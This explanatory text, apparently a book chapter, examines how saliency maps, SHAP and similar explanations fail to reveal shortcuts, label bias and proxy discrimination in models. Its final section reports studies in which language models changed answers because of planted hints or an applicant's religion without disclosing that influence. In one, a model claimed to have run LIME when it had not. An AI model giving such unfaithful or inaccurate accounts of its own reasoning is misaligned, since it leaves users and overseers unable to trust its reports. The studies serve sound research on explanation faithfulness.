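Real shortcuts often come from ordinary medical routine. In skin-cancer photographs, plasters appeared mostly beside harmless moles, so models learned to treat a plaster as a sign that the mole was harmless, according to *Ensuring medical AI safety*. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* mentions the fonts that hospitals use for labels, and portable scans of patients lying down, which are more common in severe disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) adds chest drains, which are tubes used to treat conditions such as a collapsed lung. A model that relies on the drain will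 do well on patients who have already been treated, but may miss those who haven't been diagnosed. The same paper notes that networks can infer a patient's race from medical images in ways that human experts can't see, so a shortcut may be invisible to people.

### Detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, researchers built thousands of models to detect COVID-19 in medical images. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined whether such models recognised the disease. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, few developers had released their trained models, so the team trained hundreds of similar networks using the published methods.

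The team's first dataset copied the approach of the published studies. Because the disease was new, such datasets tended to take positive images from one source and negative images from another. Janizek calls this worst-case confounding, because a network can get every answer right by learning to tell the two sources apart. The networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources. According to the University of Washington's Allen School, where the team worked, the networks' accuracy fell by half on images from other hospital systems.

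The researchers then used explanations to find out what the networks had learned. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the image corners, the diaphragm or the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right. As a check, the team trained generative networks to alter negative images until they resembled positive ones, and the reverse. The original networks usually misclassified the altered images, so the generators must have changed features that those networks used. The team also swapped the text markers between a positive and a negative image and found that the networks' performance depended on the markers.

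A second dataset came from a single region, so the researchers expected its positive and negative images to differ less. But networks trained on it lost a similar amount of accuracy on external data. Sick and healthy patients from the same region may still have been X-rayed on different scanners or in different ways. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital contribute both positive and negative images, which addresses the cause more directly.

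This is probably the best case for using explanations to find faults. They helped the team move from an unexplained drop in accuracy to a specific claim about text markers, which the team could test by editing images. But the drop had first appeared in the external test, and the researchers were already suspicious when they looked at the heatmaps. Janizek also warns that such a model may seem to behave well on a few X-rays and that the problems become clear only over many images.

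*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) examined three published COVID-19 models. All did very well on test images from a popular open dataset but much worse on other data. Clinicians who reviewed 500 heatmaps saw that the models often focused on bones and soft tissue rather than the hazy patches in the lungs typical of the disease.

A developer can also inherit a shortcut by building on someone else's model. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), a model already trained on medical images judged pairs of COVID-19 X-rays similar because both images had text on them. The paper's explanation method revealed this by showing which parts of each pair produced the similarity.

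### Shortcuts that cover the whole image

Removing the text markers would not have removed every shortcut. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) studied contrast and sharpness, which vary with a hospital's equipment and image processing. Both affect the whole X-ray, including the lungs, so a heatmap that highlights the lungs could mean that the network is detecting either pneumonia or the scanner.

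Zhang and colleagues looked for these shortcuts without using explanations. They took 46,894 X-rays with no disease findings, divided them at random into two groups and altered the contrast or sharpness of one group. A network trained to tell the groups apart could only learn to detect that alteration. They then tested it on COVID-19 datasets. If it could separate positive from negative images, the two sets must differ in contrast or sharpness.

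They measured this by AUC, the probability that a network gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On COVIDx, a widely used open dataset, the sharpness detector scored 0.84 and the contrast detector 0.81. On three datasets curated by medical professionals, both scored between 0.45 and 0.56.

Zhang and colleagues also compared a COVID-19 model trained on COVIDx with one trained on data from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group that collected positive and negative cases at the same hospitals over the same months.

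| Training data | AUC on same-source images | AUC on three external datasets |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57–0.61 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.75–0.79 |

Anyone who chose a model by testing it on data from the same source as its training data would have picked the one that barely beats guessing on data from other sources. The detectors can also check a dataset before anyone trains a model on it, but each finds only the property it was trained to find.

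### Planting a shortcut on purpose

In the COVID-19 studies, nobody knew in advance which shortcuts the models used, so researchers could not count how many the heatmaps missed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, avoided this problem by adding the shortcuts themselves. They used hand X-rays labelled by stage of bone development, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of dogs labelled by breed. In each experiment they added one signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to all the training images of a single class, such as the hand X-rays of children before puberty.

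They first confirmed that the model relied on the signal. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer for image $x$, and $j$ is the class that had the signal in training, the score is

$$P\bigl[f(x+\text{signal})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\bigr]$$

This is the share of images that switch to class $j$ when the researcher adds the signal, counting only images the model would otherwise put in another class. A model counted as *spurious* if the share was above 0.85 and as *normal* if it was below 0.10 for every signal and class.

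The researchers then compared heatmaps from the two models using a measure of visual similarity. Their rule of thumb is that 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range of scores across four attribution methods for the hand X-rays.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Meaning of a high value | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | Spurious model on images with the signal, and an ideal heatmap that highlights only the signal | The method finds a shortcut that the user already suspects | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
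| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal models, both on images without the signal | Nothing would alert a user who doesn't suspect it | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal models, both on images with the signal | The normal model also appears to use the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The methods found the tag when the image contained it, but none found the blur. They also raised false alarms. When the normal model received images with the tag, its heatmaps scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to the ideal heatmap for a model that relies on the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore a good reason to test the model, but doesn't prove that the model uses the tag. Guided Backprop was best at finding the tag but also raised the most false alarms, as one would expect from a method that mostly traces outlines.

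The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert a user who didn't know about the tag. But the spurious model's heatmaps did differ from the normal model's, even on ordinary images: for three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39. A hospital with a single model, however, would have no normal model to compare it with, and two separately trained networks may produce different heatmaps anyway.

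The other two kinds of explanation also depended on knowing what to look for. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripe and the blur, it detected the first two but not the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. Its scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist or finger joints, did not reveal that anything was wrong. A related program that finds concepts automatically, by cutting images into segments, isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripe or the blur.

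Influence functions, the third kind of explanation, rank the training images by how much they affected a prediction. When a test image had the signal, more of the top-ranked images also had it if the model was spurious. However, the user had to choose such a test image and notice the pattern. A standard quality check for these rankings measures the share of top-ranked images from the correct class, and this share improved for the spurious model.

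In one study, 200people judged whether a model that identifies dog breeds was ready for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings are given below.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
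|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, participants gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 when they saw a heatmap or concept scores, one point lower than when they saw no explanation. These explanations made them hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. Only participants who had been warned and saw concept scores rejected it. Participants who saw training images gave both models a median of 3, with or without a warning, so the images did not help them tell the models apart.

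### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that these measures underestimate explanations. They applied the measures to heatmaps of pure noise, which scored 0.965 out of 1 for known signal detection, showing that the measures are hard to interpret. They proposed testing instead whether a computer can detect from an explanation that the model uses a shortcut.

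For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier on explanations from 70 networks in each group to tell the two groups apart. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows the results for heatmaps on two sets of computer-drawn shapes.

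| Images | Small square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, all images | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| Flat shapes, unaffected classes without the signal | 59% | 69% | 61% |
| 3D shapes, all images | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| 3D shapes, unaffected classes without the signal | 100% | 99.7% | 98.4% |

The most surprising rows are those for unaffected classes, whose images did not contain the signal and did not belong to the class that had it in training. For the 3D shapes, the classifier was still almost always right on these rows. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person looking at these heatmaps would see no obvious sign of a shortcut.

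The two papers are therefore compatible, because heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut that people cannot extract by looking. However, the classifier learned from 140 networks whose use of the same signal was already known, and a hospital would not have such a set. The shortcut was unknown only in the sense that nobody pointed it out in the image. A developer who could train 100 networks without the shortcut would do better to use one of them.

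### Newer ways of finding shortcuts

Research in 2025 and 2026 has made it easier to investigate a suspected shortcut. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) compares the heatmaps of three models: the model under investigation, one that predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex, and one trained on data balanced for that attribute. If the first two still emphasise the same regions after the researchers allow for what the balanced model emphasises, the model under investigation may be using the attribute. The method then groups images with similar patterns, because an average heatmap for the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. Some groups had much higher error rates, so an auditor could inspect those first. But the auditor must name the attribute beforehand and have enough data to train the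 balanced model.

Other methods test for a suspected shortcut by changing the input. *RoentMod* (2025) does this by editing chest X-rays, partly because experts otherwise have to review large sets of heatmaps. *UNMASK* (2026) runs a quick first check and then does something similar for text. Suppose a model sorts patients' letters into urgent and routine, and the word "ambulance" is common in urgent ones. The first check looks only at routine letters. If the model mislabels them as urgent more often when they contain the word, it may be relying on the word. The next step is to rewrite letters and see whether the model's answer changes.

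*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests a method for detecting shortcuts in models that combine images with text. The method looks for shifts in how much a model relies on each. For example, a planted hospital marker made a model that had relied mainly on the text rely mainly on the image. The method flagged every case with an image shortcut and 73.8% of those with a text shortcut, with no false alarms among the clean cases tested. A more sensitive setting detected 81.0% of the text shortcuts but wrongly flagged 6.7% of the clean X-ray cases. The method only works if the shortcut changes how much the model relies on image or text, as the planted ones did.

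Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects is still difficult. SpRAy, a method from 2019, sorts a model's heatmaps into clusters so that a person can look for odd ones. Delzer and Bender tested it with little data and very few images that lacked the shortcut, and it performed poorly when the features were complex or the imbalance was severe. They also found that correction methods based on explanations generally did better than the alternatives, and that the most consistent one added counterfactual images to the training data. Most of the methods, however, required information about which images contained the shortcut.

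Some newer tools suggest possible shortcuts in words. *UNBOX* (2026) needs neither the training data nor the model's internals, and found that an image model recognised baseball players largely by general cues of outdoor sport. *Position* (2025) proposes using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into separate concepts, to find spurious correlations that nobody had thought of. Someone who knows the field still has to decide which of the listed concepts the model should not rely on.

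### What a clean-looking explanation rules out

Many heatmaps look sensible whether or not the prediction is right. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They scored each heatmap by how strongly it concentrated on the chest, with 1 meaning no more than if the colour were spread evenly over the image. When their convolutional network reported a disease finding, the median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site for both correct and incorrect findings, and fewer than 3% of heatmaps scored below 1.

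They then compared how well this concentration and the network's confidence separated correct findings from incorrect ones. The figures are AUCs for the convolutional network, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test site | Heatmap's concentration on the chest | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence was only a modest guide, but it was better than the heatmap measure at every site. Adding the heatmap measure to a confidence-based detector brought no meaningful improvement, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse. Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, and a radiologist might notice that a heatmap highlights the wrong part of a lung. But a busy reader is likely to check for the same thing, and these heatmaps had passed the scrambling test.

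A clean heatmap is most informative about a visible, localised signal that the reader already suspects. Adebayo and colleagues advise using an image that contains the signal and a heatmap that explains the class the signal goes with. If a reliable method then gives the hospital tag almost no weight, the model probably didn't use the tag for that image. A clean heatmap for an image without the tag is almost no evidence about whether the model uses the tag. A clean heatmap also doesn't rule out contrast, sharpness or a chest drain lying across the lung, because the model could use any of these while the heatmap highlights the right organ.

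Whether a reader finds a shortcut also depends on how many images they check. If a shortcut affects 2% of X-rays, a random sample of 20 has a 67% chance of containing no affected images. A reader would need to check about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and might still not notice the shortcut.

Once someone suspects a particular signal, it is usually better to add it to images or remove it and count how often the model's answer changes. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to establish which models relied on spurious signals, and it detected reliance on the blur, which none of the heatmaps reliably revealed.

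## Biased labels and unrepresentative test data

Editing the input can expose a suspected shortcut, but premise 4 can also fail in ways that such edits would not reveal. The recorded outcome may differ systematically from the outcome that matters, which is called *label bias*, or the records may leave out people whose outcomes would have changed what the model learned. SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals do not test for either problem.

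### A health-risk model that predicted cost

American health systems use commercial models to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used model with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital. The model's features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients whose risk scores were above the 97th percentile.

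At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The label caused this gap, because the developer had trained the model to predict medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because of barriers to getting care and differences in how doctors treated them.

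By one common test, the model was fair. A score $R$ is calibrated across two groups for an outcome $Y$ if people with the same score have the same average outcome:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R=r,\ \text{Black}]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R=r,\ \text{White}]$$

This was roughly true when $Y$ was cost, but false when $Y$ was illness. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients cost $4,995.

Obermeyer and colleagues did not produce explanations for individual patients, so this example uses an invented, simplified model to show how reasonable a faithful explanation could look. The model predicts a patient's cost next year as $1,000 per chronic condition plus 60% of last year's spending. The average patient has two conditions and spent $5,000 last year, so the average prediction is $5,000. The programme accepts anyone with a prediction above $10,000. Patients A and B are equally ill, but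 B could not get time off work for several appointments.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Spending last year | $14,000 | $9,000 |
| Predicted cost | $12,400 | $9,400 |
| SHAP score for conditions | +$2,000 | +$2,000 |
| SHAP score for spending | +$5,400 | +$2,400 |
| Accepted | Yes | No |

A doctor would find nothing odd in the explanation for patient B. More illness and treatment than average raise the predicted risk, though not quite enough. Both cost predictions may even be exactly right. The weight on past spending might make a careful reader ask what the model predicts, but heavy spending is also a plausible sign of illness.

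To find the fault, the researchers needed health records that showed how ill the patients really were. They then trained new models on the same kinds of features, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
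| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The developer also repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The paper's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation rather than a retrained model. In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off.

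Human review did little to correct the problem. Doctors could consider patients above the 55th percentile for the programme and also saw information from their medical records. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues point to similar gaps elsewhere. Policing models predict recorded crime, which partly reflects where the police look, and hiring models predict supervisors' ratings, which can reflect their prejudices.

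### When only some outcomes are known

A lender knows whether someone repaid only if it gave that person a loan. Researchers call such outcomes *selective labels* because an earlier decision determines which cases have labels. For example, loan officers might interview applicants, approve those with low incomes only if they seem especially reliable, and not record their impressions.

| | Low income | High income |
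|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 200 | 900 |
| Approved and repaid | 180 (90%) | 810 (90%) |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 480 of 800 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Would repay if everyone got a loan | 660 (66%) | 890 (89%) |

The last two rows are missing from the lender's files. A model trained on the approved borrowers predicts 0.90 for both groups, so the SHAP score for income is zero. That score describes the model accurately, and a test on held-out borrowers from the same files would confirm the 90%. If the lender then dismissed its loan officers and approved everyone the model scored highly, 34% of the low-income borrowers would default.

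Approval is a collider here, since income and the officer's impression both affect it. Among approved borrowers, a low income therefore goes with a good impression, which hides the difference between the income groups. Adding more approved borrowers would not fix this. Based on the files, the share of low-income applicants who would repay could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the 800 refused applicants would have repaid, to 98%, if all of them would have.

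The lender could find out whether the people it normally refuses would repay by approving a small random sample of them. Some would default, which would cost the lender money. Hospitals usually can't do the same, because they can't send severely ill patients home at random to see who survives.

### Discrimination through proxies

A model that leaves out a protected attribute can still discriminate through a *proxy*, such as postcode in a segregated city. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) give the example of a parole model that excludes ethnic origin but uses the number of previous offences, which can reflect past racial bias in policing. Removing every feature affected by similar bias might leave the model with almost no data.

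An explanation that lists "previous offences" gives a reason most people would accept. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people notice bias behind such a reason. Its 350 participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers added an invented sex to each real loan record, so that women repaid on time less often than men. Some participants saw the applicant's sex. Others saw the applicant's university instead, which was sometimes a women's college. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women.

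Explanations showed how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. They helped participants notice the unfairness when the feature responsible was sex, but not when it was university. In both versions, participants who saw explanations accepted fewer women than those who saw only the predictions. Even participants who recognised the bias tended to follow the biased predictions.

The participants' measured accuracy also rose, but the researchers had built the bias into the outcomes, so agreeing with a biased model made a participant more accurate. The rise is therefore not evidence that explanations improved their decisions. Anyone who judges explanations by accuracy on biased labels will have the same problem.

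After the first round, the researchers told all participants that the model accepted women at only about 65% of the rate for men. They also told some participants which universities had mostly female students. In the university version, participants who had both explanations and disclosures became more aware of the unfairness and accepted more women. Without explanations, disclosing the bias and the link between university and sex raised awareness but did not make decisions significantly fairer. The explanations did not show this link, but they were useful once participants knew about it. Since everyone received some disclosure between the rounds, practice may account for part of the change.

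### What people do when an explanation mentions gender

Goyal and colleagues varied what the model used. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) kept the AI's recommendations fixed and varied only which words were highlighted. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each one described a professor or a teacher. The AI was right about eight, and its six mistakes all followed gender stereotypes. It labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

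One group saw only the recommendations. The second also saw LIME highlights from a model trained on task-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The third saw highlights from a model trained on words that predict gender, such as "husband", "wife" and pronouns. Both models gave the same recommendation for every biography.

| Highlighted words | Correct decisions | Rated fairness of the AI (1 to 5) |
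|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | Not asked |
| Task-related | 56.9% | 3.53 |
| Gendered | 58.0% | 2.54 |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, and following the AI every time would have given 57.1%. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that participants overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when it highlighted gendered words. But they were no better at choosing which recommendations to override.

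The extra overrides still spread the errors more evenly between women and men. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of men professors. Gendered highlights halved this gap, from about 19 points to 9.7, partly because participants mistook more men for teachers. Task-related highlights widened it. An employer that measured only the gap might conclude that gendered highlights had helped people find the AI's mistakes, when they had mainly changed who was misclassified.

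Treating a gendered word as a warning sign is sensible, but the model whose explanations had no gendered words made exactly the same stereotyped mistakes. The researchers had chosen biographies on which the two models agreed, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice. It does show that readers can rate the same recommendations as fair or unfair depending on the words shown beside them. Readers can also wrongly distrust a model for using sex, as in the blood-marker example, where the model needed the patient's sex to be accurate.

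A more recent experiment, reported in *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), used explanations that never mentioned gender. Participants acted as hiring managers and chose between pairs of candidates, each shown with a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. They made 20 choices alone, 20 with an AI assistant and 20 alone again. For some participants, the assistant recommended the man whenever a man and a woman competed. For others, it recommended the woman. Half the participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, such as that the assistant would have recommended candidate B if that candidate's education score had been higher.

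These explanations were plausible but false. The assistant was a fixed rule, and no improvement in education would have changed its choice between a man and a woman. Participants followed the assistant about 70% of the time when the candidates had similar qualifications, and the explanations did not significantly change that rate. Only 8 of 294 participants mentioned a systematic bias when asked whether they had noticed anything about the tool. The question was optional, so a few more may have noticed without saying so.

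The assistant also affected people's choices after it was removed. Those who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender it had favoured, while those who had seen counterfactuals shifted towards the other. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked an unconscious resistance. The result was unexpected and rests on 130 people divided among four groups, so it needs repeating. Even if it holds, a shift from preferring men to preferring women would not mean that people were judging candidates on their qualifications.

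### Test sets that share the fault

Held-out cases from the same source as the training data have the same label bias, selective labels and shortcuts. The health-risk model would do well on held-out patients because their recorded outcome is also cost, and the lender's model would do well on held-out borrowers because they had also impressed a loan officer.

External test data can reveal a shortcut, as it did for the COVID-19 models, but may not reveal label bias. Testing the health-risk model on data from a second hospital that also recorded cost would confirm its accuracy. An industry evaluation of the ten most widely used models of this type, cited by Obermeyer and colleagues, did judge them by how well they predicted cost. An external test therefore needs a better outcome measure as well as different patients.

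A sound label does not help much if the test includes too few people from the group in question. Suppose a model makes 3 errors among 30 patients from a minority group. The observed error rate $\hat p$ is 10%, but the true rate could be quite different. A standard 95% confidence interval, known as the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

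where $n$ is the number of people tested and $z=1.96$.

| Errors | People tested | Range for the true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0% to 11% |
| 3 | 30 | 3% to 26% |
| 30 | 300 | 7% to 14% |
| 300 | 3,000 | 9% to 11% |

If the error rate for everyone else is 5%, the three errors don't show whether the model is worse for this group or equally good. Even if the model had made no errors on the 30 people, its true error rate for the group could still be twice everyone else's. Overall accuracy would barely reflect a much higher error rate in this group. In a test of 1,000 patients, a rise from 10% to 26% would add only about five errors, lowering overall accuracy by about half a percentage point.

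Sensible explanations for all 30 patients would not narrow the interval, because they add no outcome data. The interval accounts only for chance. It assumes that the 30 patients resemble the group's future patients and that their recorded outcomes are correct.

### Grading the evidence behind a model

People who have to rely on a model rarely have time to check all this from scratch. In medicine, reviewers use structured appraisal tools such as *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which updates a 2019 tool to cover both traditional statistics and machine learning. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. Both sets cover the participants and data sources, the features, the outcome and the analysis.

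| What the reviewer asks | A problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Do the people in the data represent the target population? | The records contain only approved borrowers |
| Did the researchers define and assess the outcome appropriately? | The files count every late payment as a default |
| Was the sample size reasonable? | The test is too small to estimate the error rate |
| Did the researchers keep training data out of the test? | The same patients appear in both |
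| Does the outcome match the intended use? | The model predicts cost, but the hospital wants to find illness |

The last question concerns what the tool calls *applicability*, which reviewers rate separately. Insurers record cost carefully, so a study of how well the health-risk model predicts cost could get good marks for its outcome. Reviewers would notice the fault only when they stated that the hospital wants to find the sickest patients.

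For the testing stage, the main grade is the *risk of bias*. "Bias" here means a systematic error that makes the estimate of the model's accuracy too high or too low. It does not mean prejudice against a group, although the guidance asks reviewers to consider fairness throughout.

Reviewers combine the answers strictly. In *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a single "no" or "probably no" put a whole area at high risk of bias. In *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, one high-risk area was enough to make the overall rating high risk. A study with one unfavorable answer can therefore get the same overall rating as a study with ten, so the individual answers are more informative. Moons and colleagues report that reviews rated most studies of AI prediction models at high risk of bias, often because of small samples, badly handled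 missing data or overfitting (fitting quirks of the training data).

When the risk of bias is high, the reported accuracy is weak evidence that the model has learned how the features relate to the outcome, or that a particular prediction is right. An explanation can still be faithful to the model. But if a report gives a model's accuracy as 92% and explains a patient's risk by age and blood pressure, the explanation cannot make up for a test that was too small or used the wrong patients.

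A low risk of bias supports the accuracy figure for the population and outcome in the study. It does not establish that the model is equally accurate for a small subgroup, or that a high-scoring feature causes the outcome. It also does not show that the explanation is right, since none of the 34 questions covers whether an explanation describes the model.

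## Explanations that language models write about their own answers

SHAP and LIME calculate an explanation by running a model on many altered inputs. With a large language model, a user can instead ask why it gave its answer. The model writes its reasons as it writes any other text, choosing each word to fit the words before it. Researchers call the result a self-explanation. It may be accurate, but nothing in this procedure ensures that the reasons match what produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model has no record of its own prediction process to consult.

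Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked three models to score the features behind an answer and then describe how they had calculated the scores. ChatGPT-5 usually wrote that it had run LIME, and gave the formulas. But LIME needs many further predictions, and the model had made only one. In several replies it also called its numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a rule of thumb similar to LIME and wrote that it had not run the full algorithm. Llama 3.1, a much smaller model, described different methods for different cases.

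### Reasoning before the answer and reasons after it

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. Everything a model has written becomes part of the input for its next word, so these steps can affect the answer, unlike a justification that the user requests afterwards.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that sentences planted in models' reasoning reliably changed their answers. But the models' explanations of those answers seldom mentioned the planted reasoning, and almost never did so when it was blatantly inappropriate.

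Reasoning written before the answer is therefore more likely to be faithful, but it can still be incomplete. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) points out that even when a model needs written steps to solve a problem, those steps may leave out some of what influenced the answer. Users of commercial systems also often don't see the original steps. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

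### Planting a hint

In the usual test of faithfulness, a researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, then asks again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours that option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably influenced it. The disclosure rate is the share of these switched answers for which the model's explanation acknowledges the hint.

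Turpin and colleagues introduced hint tests in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they found that suggested answers and similar cues swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used other tests and found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied hint tests to reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off.

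Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, most released in late 2025 or early 2026. Five kinds of written hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. He scored the reasoning in two ways. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. Separately, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

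| Hint | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
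| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The row for the professor shows why the two methods differ. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but it often attributed the answer to something else. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's, but Young's hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed between the studies. Differences between models in the same test are more informative. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the models' rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong link to model size.

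Someone who reads only the final answer will usually miss the hint's influence. A rough word count found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The omissions may not be concealment, because a short final answer leaves out many things.

### A hint test on a loan file

Arcuschin and colleagues ran a similar test on loan applications. The applications in one pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and refused the other, without citing religion in either case. In its reasoning for the refusal, the ratio of debt to income was an insurmountable concern. In its reasoning for the approval, the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

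One pair is weak evidence, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The researchers therefore tested 2,500 files. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The figures below are invented, but they have the same 3.7-point difference and show how an auditor would run the test on 1,000 files, each in two versions.

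| Decision on the two versions | Files |
|---|---|
| Both approved | 600 |
| Both refused | 331 |
| Only the minority-religion version approved | 53 |
| Only the majority-religion version approved | 16 |

The decision flipped for 69 files. If religion made no difference, these would divide about evenly between the last two rows, and a split as uneven as 53 to 16 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 audits. The auditor then reads the reasons given for the 69 flipped pairs. If the reasons mention religion in 9 of those pairs, the disclosure rate is 13%.

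That rate may slightly understate how often the model discloses religion's influence, since some of the flips could be random. If random variation explains 16 flips in each direction, religion explains the other 37. Even if all nine mentions belong to those 37, the model disclosed religion's influence in only 24% of them.

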